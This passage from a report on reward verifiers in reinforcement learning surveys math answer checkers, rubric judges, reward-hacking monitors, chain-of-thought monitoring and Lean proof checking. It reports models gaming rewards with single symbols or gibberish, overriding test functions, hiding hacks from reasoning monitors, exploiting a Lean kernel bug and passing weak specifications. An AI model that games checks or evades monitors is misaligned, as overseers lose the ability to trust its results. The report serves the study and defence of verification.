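Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both quantities for verifiers of mathematical answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four collections that developers use for training and gathered two answers to each problem from models of different strengths, for a total of 8,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the answer key. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

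The researchers then tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on the answers of one strong model. All three had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on one of the harder collections and below 60% on a separate set of general science questions. Typical failures involved units and notation. For example, a rule may not match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes.

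The rules' recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Strong models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be longer expressions with more equivalent forms. The rules therefore give no reward for some correct answers to the problems where a strong model still has most to learn, and Huang and colleagues expect this to get worse as models improve.

Much of the high precision is due to the subject being mathematics. A rule is hard to exploit when a model has no easier way to satisfy it than doing the task. A mathematics problem with an answer key gives a model few ways to pass except stating the right answer, although the model may have reached it by bad reasoning. Test suites and the original check in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles are also rule-based, but both accepted wrong work.

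### Rules first, then a model for the refusals

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one, so Huang and colleagues combined them with a language model in a hybrid verifier. The rules check every answer first, and the model rechecks only the answers they reject.

Let r be the recall of the rules and m the fraction of wrongly refused answers that the model rescues. The recall of the hybrid is then

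r + (1 − r)m.

If the rules recognise 84% of correct answers and the model correctly accepts half of the rest, recall rises to 92%. Huang and colleagues report a rise of that size on their hardest dataset. The rules also prevent errors on easy correct answers, since small models sometimes reason their way to rejecting an obvious match.

The formula for errors is less favourable. Let a be the fraction of wrong answers that the rules accept, and b the fraction of the remaining wrong answers that the model accepts. The hybrid accepts

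a + (1 − a)b

of all wrong answers. If a is 1% and b is 20%, it accepts 20.8%, slightly more than the model would let through by itself at that rate. Nearly every wrong answer fails the rules and therefore reaches the model, so an agent that can fool the model can fool the hybrid. The hybrid has the recall of both parts together, but it is as exposed as its weaker part.

To test the effect on training, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once with rules alone and several times with hybrids. The table gives the precision and recall of each hybrid's judging model on answers the rules had rejected, and the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run. The average score before training was 41.0.

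| Verifier in training | Precision on refused answers | Recall on refused answers | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to verify | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |
| Rules and general-verifier, a published verifier model | 90% | 86% | 57.0 |

Adding the general model to the rules raised the score by 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer. (An earlier version of the paper put the gain at just over 3 points.) Training longer with rules alone didn't match that score. In a similar comparison on general science questions, where the rules marked only 47% of correct answers as correct, rules and model together scored 3.6 points higher than rules alone.

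Precision and recall do not predict the score after training, shown in the last column. General-verifier was far more accurate than the general model, but training with it gave a slightly lower score. Fine-tuning the general model improved both its precision and recall but removed most of the benefit of training with it.

### Why the more accurate verifier failed

After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, and its grades showed no matching improvement. Benchmark accuracy then fell, and the training run collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades with rules alone and with the general model without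 fine-tuning.

A fixed test set can easily miss such a weakness because it estimates how often a verifier errs on the answers of some existing model. If π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, the rate of accepted errors is the sum of π(y) over all wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier determines which answers are in that sum, but training changes their weights by making the policy more likely to give answers the verifier accepts.

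Suppose one answer in 100,000 is a lone brace. A test set of 2,000 answers then has about a 2% chance of containing one, so a verifier that always accepts a brace can still get an excellent score. Once training has made the brace the usual answer, nearly all the accepted work is wrong. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't measure how well a verifier resists optimisation, and improving that accuracy can make the verifier less resistant.

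Testing a verifier with deliberate attacks gives better information about its weaknesses, but doesn't reliably predict which ones a policy will learn to exploit in training. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of bad answer for about 471 problems, including empty symbols, gibberish and bare assertions that the answer was correct. Fine-tuning made the verifier more vulnerable to five of the six kinds they highlight. The success rate of misleading opening phrases, for example, rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The success rate of gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, but gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy later learned. The policy trained against the general model never exploited gibberish, although that model accepted it twice as often as the fine-tuned verifier did.

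The design of the verifier seems to matter more than its accuracy. Most of the models in the study were generative, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a confident false explanation could mislead them. One of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, accepted 77.9% of wrong answers that came with such an explanation. The study also included two discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly. None of the six highlighted patterns fooled either of them more than 1.1% of the time, and a training run with a discriminative verifier showed no reward hacking. The verifiers and policies were small and dated from 2025, so a stronger policy might find weaknesses that the 13 handwritten patterns do not cover.

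### Judges that work from a rubric

An open question, such as how a patient should manage a chronic illness, has no short correct answer to compare a response with. Developers often write a rubric instead, a list of weighted criteria for that question. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria weigh 3, 2 and 1 and an answer meets only the first two, it earns 5/6. People can inspect the criteria, as they can inspect rules, but a model still has to interpret them.

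In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of three more capable models that were not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

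Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Judge in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel judged that most of what the model was newly getting credit for was missing from its output. The rise in this share during training is stronger evidence of hacking than its level. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which similarly compares a training judge with a stronger one, points out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make the gap between their scores grow. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge to about the same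 degree.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer on the same general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. Style can sway a judge that makes such mistakes more than it can sway a test suite. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement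 Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical exploits of rubric judges.

To test whether the answers had improved, the researchers had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after its medical training with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

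The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise false or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. A rubric's author can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead.

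A stronger judge applies the existing criteria more exactly, but it can't supply one that the rubric leaves out. Still, the strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and reduced it more on science questions. The evidence on the cause is correlational, because nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics, and each configuration had just one training run. The panel could also share blind spots with the judges, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

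Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the measure rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it levelled off or reversed midway through training, around the time that the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This pattern in four runs doesn't provide the guarantee that Moya and colleagues proved impossible, but a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

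### Monitors that look for hacks during training

The hybrid verifier for mathematics would not catch the special case for "29 February 2024", because its model reviews only the work that the rules reject, and the tests accept that line. Where rules accept too much, as test suites do, a model has to review the work they accept. Requiring work to pass both checks makes cheating harder, but it also makes honest work more likely to be rejected.

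*Steering RL Training* (2025) compares several monitors in this role. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The environment ran the tests through a function named in the prompt, and the model could replace that function by defining one with the same name in its program. Nobody told the model this was possible. Before training, it tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by step 200 it hacked about 79% of new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

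The researchers then repeated the training with a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. They either penalized flagged attempts by lowering the reward or screened them out of the training update. One monitor was perfect because it ran the real tests as well as the model's own. Another was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network and flags an attempt if the result exceeds a threshold. A third used Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model, as a judge.

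| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Linear probe | 0% hacking | Hacking took hold in one run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hacking reduced | Hacking took hold in two of three runs |

Screening did worse because it only withholds the reward for a hack. It doesn't discourage related behaviour, such as replacing the tests while also giving a correct answer, and that behaviour kept increasing even when the perfect monitor removed every actual hack.

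Overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well a monitor prevented hacking. During training with a penalty, the probe was right about 80% of the time and prevented hacking completely. When the researchers added errors to the perfect monitor until it was 90% accurate, hacking averaged 15%, because it emerged in one of the runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Accuracy counts missed hacks, which earn a reward, the same as false alarms, which penalise honest work. Haiku's many false alarms also caused the models it monitored to learn noticeably less about programming.

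The run that broke out shows how a few missed hacks can be enough. A wrong but honest program earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and a program that passed earned 3.5. A flagged hack kept its 0.5. With 90% of hacks flagged, the average hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. On any problem that the model couldn't solve, hacking still paid. If flagged hacks had scored −0.5 instead, the average would have been −0.1, and hacking would have been the worse choice. But a heavier penalty also does more damage at every false alarm.

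Some signs suggested that models learned to evade the monitors. In runs where hacking took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run monitored by Haiku, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Haiku was much less accurate on long responses. In a run monitored by the probe, the programs came to include more comments, some of them untrue. There were too few runs to show that these changes caused the monitors' errors, but such evasion is possible, since Uesato and colleagues' simulated agent did learn to tamper without setting off the detector it trained against. A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, adds tasks in medical conversation and biography writing, where the hack is in what the text says and there is no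 overwritten function to detect.

The perfect monitor was a deterministic check, and it gave the best results. Models trained with it outperformed a model trained without the loophole. But building it required knowing exactly where the loophole was, and a developer who knew that would close the loophole. Probes and judges are most useful against loopholes that nobody has found yet.

### Reading what the agent writes to itself

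Reasoning models write out their thoughts in ordinary language before they act. A model used as a monitor can read these thoughts as well as the actions, which a rule about files cannot do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early trial in which GPT-4o monitored a more capable model during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected far more hacks when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the reasoning often included explicit plans to get around the tests.

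The researchers then tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained, because the model no longer mentioned its intention to cheat. In this experiment, the monitor saw only the reasoning, so a check on the actions might have caught some of this cheating. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning.

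In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally run much the same experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further figures. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the model to mention fewer of its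 hacks.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so the number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported slightly fewer hacks while the actual number rose by about a quarter.

Penalties worked well in the programming experiment and badly here, seemingly because the monitors examined different things. The perfect monitor checked whether a program passed the real tests, so the only way to avoid the penalty was to stop hacking. When a monitor reads a model's written reasoning, the model can also learn to avoid the penalty by omitting a sentence while still hacking, which is often easier than solving the problem. The linear probe falls between the two, because a model has less direct control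 over its internal activity than over its words, though training can change both.

Developers can still use a monitor model's judgment without turning it into a reward, by letting it find exploits and then changing the environment to remove them. During OpenAI's trial, the model being trained discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all the training environments. The team noticed each one and repaired the environments by hand, and the hacking rate fell sharply. Google follows a similar practice. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying "we avoid training directly against our monitors", although it does use their alerts to find and fix weak environments.

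The arrangement depends on reasoning that stays readable, and a developer can lose that readability without penalising anything. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over what its reasoning reveals than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

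## Machine-checked proof as the strongest case

An agent can fool a judging model with confident wording, and it can pass a test suite with a program that works only on the tested inputs. Neither trick works on a proof checker, which accepts a statement only after verifying every step of a complete proof. Proof checkers are deterministic and rule-based, and of all the checks in use, they come closest to being impossible to exploit, however long an agent trains.

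### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write proofs in a formal language and checks them. The best known is Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. In Lean, a proof is an object, like a number or a list, and the statement it proves is the object's type.

In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a is a proof of A and b is a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a function that takes any such pair and returns (b, a). The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, computes the type of the result. Since b proves B and a proves A, the type of (b, a) is "B and A", as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the function returned (a, b) instead, the type would be "A and B", and the kernel would reject the proof.

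Proof objects for real theorems are far too long to write by hand, so people and AI models write short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", which other parts of Lean expand into the full proof object. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The proof may come from a mathematician, a language model or a blind search. The kernel checks only the finished object, so the software that found it doesn't have to be reliable.

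This division of labour avoids the obstacle in Rice's theorem, because the kernel decides only whether a given object proves a statement, not whether the statement is true. It also causes false rejections, because a true statement earns no reward if nobody has found a proof of it.

### Why training has nothing to exploit

If the kernel has no flaws and the statement is exactly the one the designer wanted, every accepted proof is a real proof. In Moya and colleagues' notation, the hacked share q is then zero for every policy, and the average reward p equals the rate of correct work. The fine-tuned verifier for mathematical answers failed because training made the model more likely to give the few wrong answers that the verifier accepted, but under these conditions the checker accepts no wrong proofs. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows for this case because the proxy reward and the true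 reward are the same function.

A test suite can match a proof only if it covers every input, as a test of all 3,652,059 dates would. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. If the specification for the date function states the calendar rules, a function that only checks for "29 February 2024" cannot be proved correct, because it gives a wrong answer for 2028.

Both assumptions can be wrong. The kernel, or the compiler and hardware it depends on, may contain a mistake, and the statement may not express what its author meant.

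### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the release as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code with no traditional written proof. Nobody could read that much, so mathematicians had to rely on the proof checker.

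Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.) The certification used four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the proof: the formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid.

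Mathlib's formal statement is short: if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

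Sutherland (2026) logged the checks on the day of release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof's code has 175,187 modules, and the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its conclusion. A checker called nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version of con-leche stopped without a verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Stopping this way is inconvenient, but it keeps the checker from accepting an error in something it can't check.

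Isolation matters here as it does for test suites, because Lean source code can run other programs while it compiles. The Xena post describes putting Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before examining it at Anthropic's request. The writer's machine then ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a larger one. A proof checker, unlike a test suite, doesn't have to run the agent's code, so the final checks on the Riemann proof could use an export that lists the definitions and proofs but contains nothing that can run.

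### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the sequence of events. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. De Moura attributes the bug to a programming mistake in the kernel and not to a gap in Lean's logic.

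A proof of "false" is the worst error a proof checker can accept, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Such a proof works on every problem, like the mistakes that spread in Li and colleagues' experiment. An agent that found it could have earned full reward on every theorem until someone noticed.

Existing safeguards did not catch it. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, compares the theorem proved with a trusted copy of the statement and then checks the proof. The bug worked even against Comparator, according to the release note for the fix (Lean, 2026). The disproof also passed a week-old version of the checker nanoda, which had an unrelated bug instead. That bug had been reported and fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean,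 had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the official design.

Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the disproof relied on a nanoda bug someone had just reported, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. If it had, the public report helped it defeat a second checker that some users had not yet updated.

Six days before the July bug was fixed, Lean (2026) released a repair for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That one did not affect Comparator. Later Lean release notes describe several more, some of which could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. For at least one, Lean reports that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, though lean4lean probably would not have.

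### The case for several kernels

De Moura argues for independent kernels on the grounds that an invalid proof must exploit a flaw in every one of them to be accepted. The Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. If each of five kernels has a 10% chance of containing an unreported, exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all five have one is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

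Different kernels can share flaws, as lean4lean's inherited bug shows. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger bugs in two kernels at once, but an agent under training pressure can combine bugs deliberately if it knows of one in each kernel. Running more kernels therefore helps only if at least one has no flaw the agent can exploit.

On his blog, Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, disputes the value of second checkers (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). Two days after the July fix, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. He also objects to storing proof objects, because they take up a lot of memory. They are unnecessary in a design that Robin Milner introduced about half a century ago, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel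 can create theorems. Paulson thinks that systems built around proof objects tend to put too much into the kernel, which makes it harder to get right.

His complaint about size echoes Anderson's demand for a small reference monitor, and the July bug supports it. His complaint about second checkers is weaker. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof, and stored proofs allowed outsiders to check the Riemann proof with their own programs, without running any of Alpöge's code.

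Lean's developers have since tried to prove that a kernel is free of such bugs. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels and that a single command can recheck a proof with all of them. One is con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of "false" unless set theory contains a contradiction.

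That guarantee covers the checking algorithm but not the software that runs it. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche give a wrong verdict. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both languages in the same way. The checking is still partly circular, because the official kernel, the one with the July bug, checked the proof that con-leche is consistent.

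### A wager on whether experts would notice

In 2026, a formal-methods researcher with about eight years' experience and a specialist who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean made a public bet of $256 on how long a flawed proof could go undetected. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but takes at least 48 hours to be found flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine and discuss the proof. The flaw may be in the theorem's statement, or the proof may exploit a bug in Lean.

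The researcher argues that developers have strong financial reasons to use proof assistants in reinforcement learning, because the verdicts are automatic and clear. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason to expect proof assistants to be an exception. He thinks such cheating may already have happened. He is unsure whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them or found some when a model hacked its reward. He also doubts that reviewers will catch every trick, since code can be very hard to read and even hardware has weaknesses that undermine the software running on it.

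The Lean programmer agrees that more kernel bugs will appear and that some models will exploit them, but he bets that the deception won't last. Exploits tend to be fragile, so a proof that looks normal in one view is likely to look wrong in another, and Lean lets experts inspect a proof in many ways. Code that interferes with checking has to use distinctive features of the language, which a reviewer can search for. Any exploit of the kernel must also appear in the exported file, which is inert, so experts can study it without risk. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, and admits that he has thought less about misstated theorems than about bugs.

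The Riemann proof doesn't meet the terms of the bet, because it is correct. The Collatz disproof doesn't meet them either, because the researcher accepts that anyone who reviewed it could see the cheating.

Their disagreement is about published proofs of famous results, which experts examine right away. During training, the verifier accepts a proof within seconds or minutes, the agent receives its reward, and the next attempt begins without any such review. Even if the Lean programmer is right about public scrutiny, an exploit could earn rewards for a whole training run before anyone looked at it.

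### When the specification is too weak

Even a flawless kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the given statement, so the statement itself may still be the wrong one. This problem is worst in software, where someone has to write a new specification for each program. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer states a precondition, which inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which outputs must satisfy. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition on every permitted input.

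In his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used Dafny's verdicts as rewards. The tasks were programming problems from the APPS collection, with specifications in Dafny. During training with GRPO, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems, a behavior he calls specification hacking. A program that met a weak specification had a valid proof, so it earned the same reward as a real solution.

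Suppose a function should sort a list of whole numbers in ascending order, but its postcondition says only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Dafny can produce a valid proof that the program meets its specification. Each repair in the table adds a condition to those above it.

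| The output must | A wrong answer for [3, 1, 2] that still passes |
|---|---|
| Be in ascending order | [ ] |
| Have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Contain only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Contain each number as often as the input does | None |

A correct sorting program satisfies the first three specifications, but so does an agent that returns the smallest number over and over. This flaw is easy to miss at a glance. Unlike a gap in a thin test suite, it affects every input, and a stronger solver would not fix it.

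Tan removed tasks with weak or exploitable specifications and trained on the rest, letting the model see the verifier's feedback and try again. The verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and training method had both changed, the drop from 58.1% doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from hacking. But the second rise is better evidence that the model learned to write verified programs.

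Weak specifications also occur in systems that experts have carefully verified. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Other researchers removed the code that prevented duplicates, and the damaged system still passed verification.

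### Measuring the strength of a specification

Silva and colleagues define strength by counting the outputs that a specification allows. Let Q(x, y) mean that output y satisfies the postcondition for input x, and let

A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}

be the set of allowed outputs. A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input. For the list [3, 1, 2], the first sorting specification in the table allows infinitely many outputs and the last allows only [1, 2, 3].

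Their tool, DafnyCert, produces evidence that anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is weak, it makes small changes to the program until it finds a second version that also passes verification but gives a different output on some input. To show that a specification is strong, it asks Dafny to prove that

Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) imply y = y′

for every permitted input x. In practice, DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the function twice on the same input and claims that the results agree. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the function's specification and ignores its code. The claim is therefore provable only if the specification itself fixes the answer.

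One specification, labelled strong in its own benchmark, was for a function that should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. It required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert found that a program that always returns 0 would pass, although the right answer is 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1.

Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 verified functions from two research benchmarks, 91.3% of them automatically, and found that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak. In one large group of files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak. A developer who had chosen training tasks by those labels would have included many that an agent could pass without doing the work. The proportion of weak specifications may be lower in commercial software, which these benchmarks don't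 represent.

How strong a specification is, by this definition, doesn't determine whether it's right. If a function may return any position at which a number occurs in a list, the right specification is weak, because it should allow several answers. A specification that requires a list to be sorted in descending order is strong, because it allows exactly one output for each list, but it's wrong if the user wanted ascending order.

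*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward to train models that write specifications for existing programs. Passing Dafny's verifier is a poor reward on its own, because a postcondition that is always true passes for any program. SpecRL runs the program to get real outputs, and a language model then proposes plausible wrong ones. A specification must pass verification, and its score is then the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

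When the task is to sort [3, 1, 2], the wrong outputs might be [2, 1, 3], [ ], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1]. The four specifications in the table would score 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. All four pass verification, but training on the score favors the last. On a benchmark unlike its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved verification success by 50% and the completeness of its specifications by 26%, relative to a model trained only on examples.

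The score depends on which wrong outputs someone thought to include. Without [1, 1, 1] in the list, the third sorting specification would also score 100%. SpecRL reduces this risk by having a language model look for weaknesses that the list misses. The set of tests is still finite, though, and a model that trains against it could learn to reject only the listed errors.

SpecRL also scores a specification by how closely it fits the code, even if the code doesn't do what the programmer intended. If a sorting program drops duplicate numbers by mistake, the best-scoring specification requires duplicates to be dropped. DafnyCert has the same limit, because its certificates show how many answers a specification allows but not whether those answers are right.

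### What a person still has to judge

Machine-checked proof reduces what people must read. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to understand one line and the Mathlib definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. But even a short statement can easily be wrong. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false.

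That error would have been discovered, because a false statement has no proof. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement may then be very easy to prove. Reviewers and training pipelines therefore need to check statements most carefully when an agent proves them with surprising ease.

Some theorem statements are so long that they need checking too, even when the proof is machine-checked. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He considers the fact that Axiom's system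 proved the statement to be the best evidence that it is right. The proof rules out definitions that leave a real group off the list, since the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But if a definition admitted extra groups, the theorem would still be true, though weaker than intended.

A valid proof can also establish something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

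Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with an agreed informal one, though even that can be slow. Tan notes that expert mathematicians formalising a major result by Peter Scholze took a month to translate the statement of its key theorem into Lean. For most software, no agreed informal statement exists until someone writes it. A specification for the date function could fix exactly one output for every text a user might enter, and an agent could prove that its repair meets that specification. But if the specification requires 29 February 2023 to silently become 1 March, only the user can say whether they wanted that.

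## What checks cost in capability and efficiency

Even a proof checker has a drawback, since it gives no credit for true statements that nobody has proved yet. Other checks may block actions that the rules permit, or rule out legitimate methods that their designers did not foresee. Checks also take time and computing power, and people have to write the rules and keep them correct. These drawbacks don't always occur together. For example, a gate that runs in a few milliseconds may still make half of an agent's tasks impossible.

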